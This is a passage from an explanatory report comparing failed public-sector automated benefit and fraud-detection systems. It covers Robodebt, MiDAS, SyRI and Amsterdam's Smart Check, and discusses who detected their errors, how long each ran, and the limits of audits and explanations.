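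The unfairness continued after the pilot ended. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and the city's own analysis found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than the staff. One answer is that a city can switch off a new model before people depend on it, but the city should still address the caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on that bias and has postponed the report several times.

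Better safeguards may not make claimants trust AI decisions much more. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in those decisions.

### The cases side by side

The last column shows how long the agency used the system or rule, except for the childcare affair, where the count starts at the first group investigation described earlier.

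| Case | What staff understood | What claimants learned | Who exposed the error | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Some saw the fault and objected | That they owed money, with the method clear only after campaigners publicised it | Claimants, public servants, community groups and lawyers | About 4 years |
| MiDAS | No staff took part in the automatic decisions | Too little to answer the accusation | Claimants and lawyers in appeals, then the state auditor | 22 months |
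| Arkansas | Officials believed the formula was more objective than people | That their hours had fallen | Recipients and legal aid lawyers | About 3 years |
| SyRI | Unknown, because the method was secret | Nothing, unless an investigation followed | Privacy groups, a trade union and a court | About 6 years |
| Rotterdam | Not even what all the data meant | Usually not that a model had scored them | The city and its auditor, then journalists | About 4 years |
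| Smart Check | How the model weighed each fact | The facts it used, on a public register | The city's own analysts | Less than a year |
| Childcare benefits | The strict rule, but not why the model chose a case | That evidence was missing, but often not which | Parents, childcare businesses, journalists and MPs | About 5 years |

Claimants were often the first to notice that something was wrong, but they seldom stopped it alone. Stopping it usually required people who could compare many cases, such as lawyers, auditors or journalists, and then someone with the power to act. In Australia the evidence was available for years before the government acted on it. Amsterdam acted fastest because it had decided in advance what to measure and was prepared to end the pilot.

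The table is limited evidence against explanations, because in most of these cases the agency didn't give claimants a useful one. Nobody knows how many errors they would have found if it had. The Australian student, for example, would have seen the mistake immediately if her notice had shown the income the agency assumed for each fortnight.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined a system that gave Dutch students risk scores from 2012 to 2023. They used software that looks for unequal treatment without needing to know anyone's background, and applied it to data on more than 250,000 students. It detected disparities, already known from other evidence, that affected students with a non-European migration background. Such a tool could help auditors who have no data on ethnicity.

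All these systems are known because somebody managed to expose them. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their public sources favour disputes that attracted attention, and Stewart's 168 cases have a similar bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions by a public employment agency, notes how few independent evaluations there are of systems that governments use. Engstrom complains that critics keep returning to MiDAS and similar disasters instead of studying a wider range of government software, some of which makes decisions fairer and more accurate.

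This bias also affects who appears to find errors. If a caseworker in Michigan called a man, learned that he had worked for only six weeks of the quarter and dropped the accusation, there would be no lawsuit or newspaper story. Nor would there be one if he assumed the agency was right and paid the money back.
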